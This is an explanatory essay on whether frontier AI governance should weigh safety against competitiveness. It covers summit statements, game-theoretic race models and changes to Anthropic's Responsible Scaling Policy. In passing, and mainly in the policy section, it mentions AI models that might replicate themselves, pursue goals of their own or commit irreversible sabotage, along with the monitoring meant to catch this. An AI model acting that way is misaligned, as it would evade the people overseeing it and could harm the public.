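# The case that balancing safety against competitiveness is not enough for frontier AI, and the replies

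## What does it mean to balance safety against competitiveness?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Governments and developers often describe governing these systems as a balance, with enough safety to protect the public but not so much that a company or country falls behind its rivals. Critics think this approach leads to too little precaution, while defenders think the critics leave out the drawbacks of caution.

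The dispute is about catastrophic risk, which means the chance of mass death, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, or harm on a similar scale. Governments discussed this risk together in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models, whether or not anybody intends it. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they admitted that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

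Several developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. A framework might require that a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon have stronger filters and tighter security before anyone outside the company can use it.

"Competitiveness" is more ambiguous than "safety" because people use it for both a company's position against rival companies and a country's position against rival countries. A policy can harm one without affecting the other.

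### A decision in which the two pull apart

Suppose a frontier developer has finished training a model. Its testers have found that the model helps with some of the steps in making a dangerous virus, and they cannot yet tell how much. Three more months of testing would probably tell them, but a rival plans to release a comparable model next month. The developer may lose customers, revenue and some of its researchers if it waits, while releasing the model now may give any subscriber real help with making a weapon.

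By waiting, the developer loses some ground to other companies. Whether the United States also loses ground depends on the rival's nationality. If the rival is also American, the country as a whole loses rather little. If the law made every American developer wait the same three months, none would lose ground to another, but all might lose ground to Chinese developers who kept going.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a decision of this kind in late 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against theft, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers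 intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic had already told investors about this risk. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, quotes the company's share prospectus as warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

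### What people mean by balancing

In general, balancing means deciding how much safety to require by weighing it against the resulting loss of competitiveness and benefits. At least three different practices are called balancing, and they would have quite different consequences for the developer with the worrying model.

Balancing safety against competitiveness can mean weighing a model's benefits against its risks. The developer or a regulator would compare what the public loses by getting the model three months late with the expected harm that the extra testing might avert, calculated as the size of the harm multiplied by how much the testing lowers its probability. The Bletchley signatories had something like this in mind when they favoured an approach that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks". This comparison need not involve rivals. If a rival will release a comparable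 model next month, that is, if anything, a reason to keep testing, since the public can use the rival's model in the meantime.

Lawmakers who weigh a legal duty against its cost face a different question, such as whether to require three months of testing from every developer, given the expense and the chance that the danger never appears. The US think tank IFP took this approach in August 2026. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in Noahpinion, its researchers said they were not certain that the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the downsides. They therefore looked for measures that target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, have small downsides even if the danger proves unlikely, and do not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers and countries.

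Developers also balance the two by basing their safeguards on what rivals do. The testers would ask whether the rival's model will give the same help with the virus. If it will, their own model adds little to the danger that exists anyway, and waiting does little for safety. This added danger is the model's marginal risk, as opposed to its total risk. The same reasoning can make a promise of restraint depend on other developers. Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, as Tech Trenches describes it, applied only if every rival did the same.

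So the rival's launch is a reason to wait under the first practice and a reason to release under the last. Much of the argument about balancing goes wrong by treating a defence of one practice as a defence of another. The Bletchley text supports weighing benefits against risks and adopting "proportionate" rules, but nothing in it supports a developer relaxing its safeguards because a competitor has relaxed its own.

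Unlike all of these, a safety condition is a requirement that a developer must meet before development or release continues, whatever the commercial cost. Under such a condition, the developer in the example holds back its model until the test results are good enough, regardless of when its rival releases. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett describe a version for several developers, in which they test their models for dangerous capabilities and every failed test leads to a pause.

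Setting conditions still takes judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as passing and will probably consider costs when doing so. But they weigh these things beforehand, and a competitor's launch is not a reason to reopen the decision.

A condition for delay is worth less if the company that bears the cost of the delay also judges whether the condition is met. Anthropic set the condition for its own delay, and according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. The objection is fair, because an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic is applying its condition or quietly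 weighing its options. It does not make the delay a sham, though, and the blogger accepts that something moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

### What the critics object to

People who say that balancing is not enough often run together complaints that need different evidence and recommend different remedies.

Some critics accept weighing safety against competitiveness but think competition biases the result, because a developer that waits loses business while other people get most of the safety benefit. The US think tank Brookings, in *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), warned that without uniform standards there could be a "race to the bottom", in which some firms cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the consequences. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race for supremacy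 and the push for safety may be impossible to reconcile. If competition is the only problem, the remedy is a common limit that binds every frontier developer at once. Regulators, rather than competitors, could then do the weighing in much the same way.

Others object to weighing safety against competitiveness at all, at least where the harm is irreversible. Ordinary cost-benefit policy relies on correcting mistakes. A government that sets a speed limit too high can count the deaths and lower the limit. A permanent loss of control over AI could not be corrected, and there are no earlier cases from which to estimate its likelihood. On this view, developers should have to meet a safety condition regardless of how much revenue they lose.

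The pure form of this position is surprisingly hard to find. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, comes fairly close. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation with China over an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. But if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China", which again weighs safety against competitiveness.

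Others think the tradeoff is largely false, so there is little to balance. Brookings wrote that competition and safety "should not be mutually exclusive", and proposed that companies cooperate on safety standards while still competing on prices and products. Its argument is about healthy markets and antitrust law, and doesn't show that a careful company loses nothing to a careless one. The newsletter ChinaTalk makes a more specific case about countries in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow them closely, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. If American developers held each new model back for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would also have to wait to learn from it, and the gap might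 hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or research methods to use up a chunk of the American lead, though probably not all of it. The size of the tradeoff may therefore depend on the kind of rule.

The claim that safety costs little is in tension with the claim that nobody should weigh catastrophe against commercial gain. Someone who believes that no commercial gain could justify the risk doesn't need to show that the commercial loss is small, and by arguing about its size they concede that size matters. If a better estimate later doubled the cost, their argument would be weaker, though by their own principle it should not be. A campaigner can make both claims without outright contradiction by saying that nobody should weigh the two, but that anyone who insists on doing so will still favour caution. The second point is a fallback, however, and it depends on the cost estimates.

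A company can hardly lose ground to its rivals by taking a precaution that costs nothing. Brookings holds both that precautions can cost nothing and that companies can lose ground by taking them. These views are consistent because a precaution may be expensive for a company that takes it alone but cheap when every company has to take it.

Defenders of balancing have three replies. Slowing AI development delays benefits that people need now, especially in medicine. A company or country that holds back may let a less careful or less democratic rival take the lead. And legislatures tend to pass only rules that don't look too burdensome, so a campaign for stricter ones may result in no rules at all.

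In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which is also a safety condition, though a remote one.

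### How official language moved

The replies about benefits and rivals gained ground in official speech between 2023 and 2025. At Bletchley, the British prime minister, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, already spoke of seizing the opportunities of AI "while giving people the peace of mind that we will keep them safe". The Bletchley Declaration also included a wish for "pro-innovation" rules, but the meeting was named for safety. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the next two meetings in the series as the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 and the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

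In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, US Vice President Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that his administration planned to keep the United States in the lead. The Washington Times (2025) reported his best-known line, that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street, welcomed the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precautionary regulation.

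One government's speech is weak evidence of a general change, especially when compared with a text that twenty-eight countries agreed to. The G7 offers a fairer comparison because the same group of rich democracies issued statements in both 2023 and 2025. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the group's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers heavily emphasized risk, including evaluations for models that might replicate themselves. The group's 2025 Statement on AI for Prosperity does not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute after the Paris summit, and some months later the United States also removed "safety" from its institute's name.

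The British think tank Chatham House sees the same shift in the European Union, from safety towards "competitiveness", and attributes it to industry pressure and fears of an American backlash and of stifling growth. Kraus assigns much, but not all, of the responsibility to the Trump administration. France had turned against binding rules for general-purpose models by late 2023, when it had a promising developer of its own, Mistral, to consider. He also notes that work on risk continued in American states and in joint testing by several of the safety institutes, though he calls such cases increasingly the exception.

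In 2026 people inside the industry reopened the question. According to IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier developers called on the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In September Amodei also called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it for good, so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned that safety techniques need to stay ahead of what the models can do. President Trump answered that the United States must not lose its lead over China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). Amodei shares some of this concern about China. He wants democratic countries to stay ahead and accepts that they can slow down only as far as their lead allows, so the pace he calls for depends partly on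 what a rival does.

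## Why might competing developers choose too little safety?

A developer that would rather go slowly may still hurry if it expects its rivals to hurry. Several researchers have built formal models of this problem, in which companies that understand the danger and want to avoid it still end up with more of it than any of them would choose. The models differ, especially on when rivals can hold back without a government forcing them to.

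### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that three developers each own a business worth 100, and a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy all three businesses. Whoever comes to lead the market also wins a prize of 60, and each developer starts with a one-in-three chance of winning it. A developer can speed up by moving staff and computing power away from safety work. Doing so adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe and four points to its own chance of winning the prize, with those four points taken from its rivals' chances.

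If the developer speeds up, it gains 4% of 60, or 2.4, and loses 1% of 100, or 1, for a net gain of 1.4. Each rival also loses 1 from the extra danger, but the developer has no commercial reason to care about that.

The rivals can make the same calculation. If all three speed up, each again has a one-in-three chance of the prize, but the chance of catastrophe is three percentage points higher, so each is worse off by 3. A developer that slowed down alone would do even worse, because it would give up 2.4 to avoid a loss of 1.

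One cause is the hazard externality, which is the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. In the example, the three companies lose 3 in total whenever one of them speeds up, and 2 of that falls on the other two. The other cause is the contest for the prize, and neither cause would be enough without the other. If a lottery decided the prize, a developer that sped up would lose 1 and gain nothing. If a developer had to bear the whole loss of 3 itself, it wouldn't speed up for a gain of 2.4. So there is no single right answer to how much of the problem each one causes.

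The example leaves out everyone outside the three companies. Including the harm to outsiders would strengthen the case for caution, but including customers' interest in getting better AI sooner would weaken it.

This is a social dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, though all would do better if all cooperated. The preliminary paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) stresses that such dilemmas persist even when everybody understands them. Repetition can help, since players who meet repeatedly can threaten to retaliate against anyone who cheats. But the threat works only if the players are patient, the game goes on indefinitely, and everyone can see what the others are doing. Dasdan thinks AI development fails these conditions, though that depends partly on how much developers can find out about each other.

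### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race in which only the first finisher matters. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

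A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is that if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n when there are n teams, disaster is now more likely by ε. That makes an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

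s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of a half and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams face an 80% chance. If enmity falls to a half, two teams take full precautions and five face a 60% chance of disaster. Danger also falls as μ rises, because a team gains less by skimping on safety when differences in capability are large.

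Information can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows the other's capability as well as its own, because a leader with a close runner-up then knows that it has to take risks to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team that took big risks is then less likely to win.

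The model makes the strong assumptions that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that each team chooses only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also points out that every team gets zero after a disaster, so the disaster harms all of them equally. That is reasonable for human extinction, but less so for an accident that mostly ruins the company responsible. In that case, teams would have less to fear from a careless rival winning, and less reason to cut corners to prevent it.

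### Dividing the industry among more developers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams don't have budgets, so adding a team adds a competitor without taking resources from the others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examine what happens when more firms share the same resources. Their firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down.

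When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. The industry moves faster, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives, even though total spending hasn't changed. This is a problem for Brookings's view that healthy competition and safety go together. A merger that hurts customers might still reduce catastrophic risk, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve matters in some circumstances.

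They also find that firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are few of them, but that above a critical number they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it raced. It therefore loses little by competing and may win.

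So an executive could sincerely think the race is a mistake and still be right, commercially, to stay in it. Bueno de Mesquita similarly concludes that executives who ask for regulation may do so out of self-interest and not just public spirit, because a rule for the whole industry relieves their companies of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

In the same model, holding developers back does not always improve safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources may lower the risk because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. A tax on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry of two or three companies.

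### When rivals can hold back together

Real developers can watch each other and change course, which makes cooperation easier than in a race where everyone chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to one and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is below the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when at least one firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, and the risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

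A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms slow down from full speed to the safe speed, which is a fraction g of full speed, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because it makes less progress but so does its rival. If only one slows down, it gives up (1 − g)α. Slowing down together therefore costs a firm less than slowing down alone, and these two amounts are the thresholds between racing and restraint.

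Fudenberg and Koh compare them with an "effective hazard", the steady rate of disaster that would hurt a racing firm as much as the changing risk it actually faces:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain permanent pacing from a level start at the safety line.
- Between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from what both are doing.
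- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

In the middle range, each firm would prefer to pace, but only if it believes the other will too. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows down. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. It would have earned 0.3448 by racing from the start, so slowing down alone is a mistake, though the difference is small.

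The top range supports the defenders of balancing, since it shows that companies may restrain themselves without law or goodwill if the danger to their own profits is great enough. But that condition is demanding because the firms count only their own lost profits, not other people's deaths. A danger that would horrify the public could still fall into a lower range. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms could sustain pacing more easily if they took some of the wider losses into account.

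If capability is already far ahead of safety, a firm may do better to race, even if it would have paced from a better starting point. This is because a pause would take a long time to work, and existing models would continue to create risk in the meantime. Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier, but racing remains an equilibrium in some cases even when safety research is very fast.

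Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a rival sees a firm's new capabilities only when the firm deploys them, after a lag L, the firm can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival retaliates. When the danger is high enough, the firms keep pacing themselves however long the lag. When it is moderate, they do so only if the lag is short enough, and when it is low, pacing breaks down however short the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, track progress inside the companies.

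Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information, because what competitors can do with it depends on the kind of race. If each team makes only a single choice, learning that a rival is close can only lead it to take more risks. In a continuing race, a firm can use the same knowledge to punish a rival that cheats, so the rival has less to gain by cheating. Frontier developers release model after model and adjust their plans as they go, so a continuing race describes them better, at least until one of them is close to a decisive lead.

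### How much of the race comes from the prize

None of these results shows how large the effect might be. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates its size for a scenario, though the figures are not forecasts. He models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers.

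Let F be the capability of a lab's best model, running from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and let S be the stock of safety knowledge. The danger at any moment is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which builds up month by month. The term k(F) × dF/dt is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It grows with the speed of progress, dF/dt. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. The hazard summed over the whole takeoff is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

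A pause therefore stops the step hazard and lets safety knowledge grow, but it also prolongs the danger from existing models. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month of delay the "value of a month", and asks how high it must be before a lab will accept the delay.

Under a common rule that binds all three labs, waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the danger by at least 0.25% a month. This equals the discount rate, because labs that wait together lose only by having their profits come later. A racing lab needs a reduction of 8.3% a month, about 33 times as much. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this. The hazard externality adds 0.5 points, because each lab bears only a third of the danger from its own speed and so needs three times the reduction. The contest for the commercial prize adds the remaining 7.5 points, given Gan's assumption that a year's head start multiplies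 a lab's odds against any one rival by 2.5.

Racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. When they all follow the rule that is best for them jointly, they put 0.06% into capability research, take 69 months and face a 5.8% chance of catastrophe.

Gan separates the effects of the contest and the hazard externality by removing them one at a time. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% over the two orders. As in the invented example, each force makes the other worse, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates needs only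 a third of the reward to make speed worthwhile.

Gan repeats the exercise for a takeoff with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest still matters in that case, but on average it explains less than half of the gap.

| | 75% chance at full speed | 25% chance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Racing lab's required value of a month, as a multiple of the common rule's | 33 | 6.9 |
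| Gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Gap closed by removing the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

On these figures, reducing the advantage of arriving first looks more urgent if the danger is very high. If the danger is lower, holding each company responsible for the harm it might do to others becomes more important, although most of the benefit still comes from doing both.

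In Gan's baseline, each lab races harder when there are more labs. Two labs would put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three labs, those figures rise to 50% and 75%. This result agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but it depends on how the danger grows with the number of labs. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, the share of computing power each puts into research can fall as rivals join, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

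Perfect openness would also solve the problem in Gan's model. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so all would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out. Their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model doesn't include.

### Single pledges and safety audits

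Restraint by one developer reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the common rule's level, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if all three labs followed the rule.

According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can credibly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and by speeding up if it is small. His baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two. So these models don't settle whether an ordinary pledge would encourage or discourage restraint by others. Anthropic's six-week delay is also a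 far smaller step than the one Gan simulates.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. He concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much as before by going faster, and that it could reduce the danger only through better safety work.

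To test how much a larger safety effort could achieve, he requires every lab in the model to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. The labs undo part of the benefit by raising research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. With the same safety requirement and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1%. If audits make safety research more productive without changing its share, the labs also respond to the lower danger by racing faster, which cancels roughly 26% to 34% of the gain.

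This is a serious objection to relying on audits alone, but the contrast between 53.6% and 4.1% makes audits look weaker than they are. In the model, the labs put a quarter of their computing power into safety and three quarters into research, which leaves nothing for customers. They can do this because revenue from customers doesn't count towards their payoff. Real companies need that revenue, so they probably couldn't speed up as much in response.

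Gan's common rule is also extremely strict. It makes the takeoff 51 months longer than the race and almost stops capability research at the start. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most twelve months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%, compared with 53.6% under the safety requirement with no speed limit. Audits that moved a quarter of computing power into safety would therefore do almost as well as a one-year delay, but nothing in the accord would make companies move that much.

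### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, for which Lifland wrote his call for a pause. Both figures are judgments by people who are more worried than most. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't ask specifically about a takeoff at full speed, so the comparable figure should be higher, but there is no good way to tell by how much.

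The estimate of the contest's importance is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gan inferred how much companies value a head start instead of measuring it. He assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, calculated how much of that share could be explained by discounting and the hazard externality, and attributed the rest to the contest. Anything else that makes companies hurry would therefore be counted as an effect of the contest. For example, if executives hurry because they believe the danger is small, the estimate would attribute their haste to a desire to win. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push the share above the assumed 50%, so none of it is attributed to the contest.

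The common rule in the model is the best one for the labs, not for society. It leaves out the people who would benefit from better AI sooner, so it understates the harm of very long delays. It also leaves out everyone outside the labs whom a catastrophe would harm, and counting them would favour more caution. Economists who weigh growth against risk make this wider comparison, but Gan's paper doesn't attempt it.

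Delay reduces risk in the model only because safety knowledge keeps growing while capability stands still or moves slowly. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would add risk by prolonging exposure to dangerous systems, and neither the racing labs' plans nor the common rule would include it. Gan assumes in his baseline that a month of safety research is equally useful at every level of capability. If researchers learn mostly by studying stronger models, a delay early in the takeoff would achieve less than he calculates. A short takeoff also makes each month of exposure more dangerous, and when it lasts less than about 13 months, the model can't reproduce the assumed race.

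Gan's paper is a new preprint. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of the output himself. The paper's exact percentages deserve little confidence. There is much stronger support for the claim that a company will take too much risk when rivals share the harm and the winner takes the prize, because the other models lead to the same conclusion in different ways. However, Fudenberg and Koh show that the claim can fail when the danger to profits is high enough.

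### Whether customers and courts already reward safety

A defender of balancing can reply that the models leave out the ordinary reasons companies avoid harming people. Customers prefer products they can trust, a scandal damages a company's reputation, and accident victims can sue. If these pressures are strong, a careful developer may win more business than a reckless one.

The models can account for customers' preferences. In the invented example, a developer gains 1.4 by speeding up, so it would hold back if its customers' response reduced its payoff by more than that. In Gan's model, a head start is worth less if customers care less about who was first. If it counted for half as much as he assumes, racing labs would put 8% of computing power into research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49% without any regulation.

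Customers can reward only the safety they can see. A business will notice if a model leaks its data or gives dangerous advice. It can't easily notice that a developer's latest training run raised the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, particularly if the model is still used only inside the company. So the market may reward reliability and privacy while doing little about the risks that worry the critics. Reputation is also a weak incentive to prevent a global catastrophe, because the catastrophe would hurt careful companies as well as the one that caused it.

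Liability deals more directly with the hazard externality, because it makes a company pay for harm to others. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that the race will stop only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. If each of Gan's three labs counted all the danger its own research creates for the group, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33%, even though they would still be competing.

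The threat of a larger court judgment after a catastrophe would change little, because in all of these models the catastrophe already wipes out the developer's profits and leaves nothing for a court to take. Liability could still help if the company had to pay in advance, for instance through compulsory insurance with premiums that rise with the danger. The insurer would need a way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, using information that the developer may prefer not to share.

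## How have AI companies weighed safety against their rivals?

The race models predict that developers will take more risk when they expect their rivals to do the same. Several frontier developers accept part of this in their safety frameworks, where they explain how they would respond to a less careful competitor. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of these frameworks, began in 2023 as something close to a safety condition, but since a rewrite in 2026 much of what Anthropic promises has depended on what its competitors do.

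### The promise of 2023 and its exception

Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers have also drawn on them.

Under its original scaling policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if the safeguards for the next level of dangerous capability weren't ready in time. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The commitment applied to the total risk from Anthropic's models, however careless its rivals were.

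Williams and Freund explain that the first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2.0, of October 2024, had a much wider exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without "equivalent" protections, in which case Anthropic would also press the US government to act. This could apply to an ordinary competitor that was slightly ahead and slightly less careful. The wider exception appeared in a footnote, but Williams and Freund conclude that it made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

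In early 2026 the next threshold in Anthropic's policy would be crossed by a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of changes to the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the new one didn't include the threshold.

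### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In the introduction, the company attributes the change to a collective action problem, which no developer can solve alone. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that "this situation has not yet arisen", but it changed the policy because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

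Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

| Danger threshold in version 3.0 | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security, or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
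| Helping expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and share the most worrying scenarios with policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security against state-level thieves |
| Opportunities for AI systems to commit sabotage with irreversible effects | Describe the systems' abilities, the monitoring and the overall risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that the systems won't commit such sabotage |
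| AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test the models' alignment | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users, nor insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

The middle column mostly lists work that Anthropic can do, while the right-hand column sets safety standards that a developer has to meet. A company can complete every task in the middle column and still have a dangerous model. Anthropic does expect to meet the recommended standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. For AI that speeds up AI research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

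Anthropic has replaced the old promise with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" but promises to grade itself on. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must explain in the report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, which is an explicit form of balancing. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

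In an appendix Anthropic sets out when it would still hold back because of what competitors are doing:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
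- If there is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match their precautions or do better, and will delay until it can.
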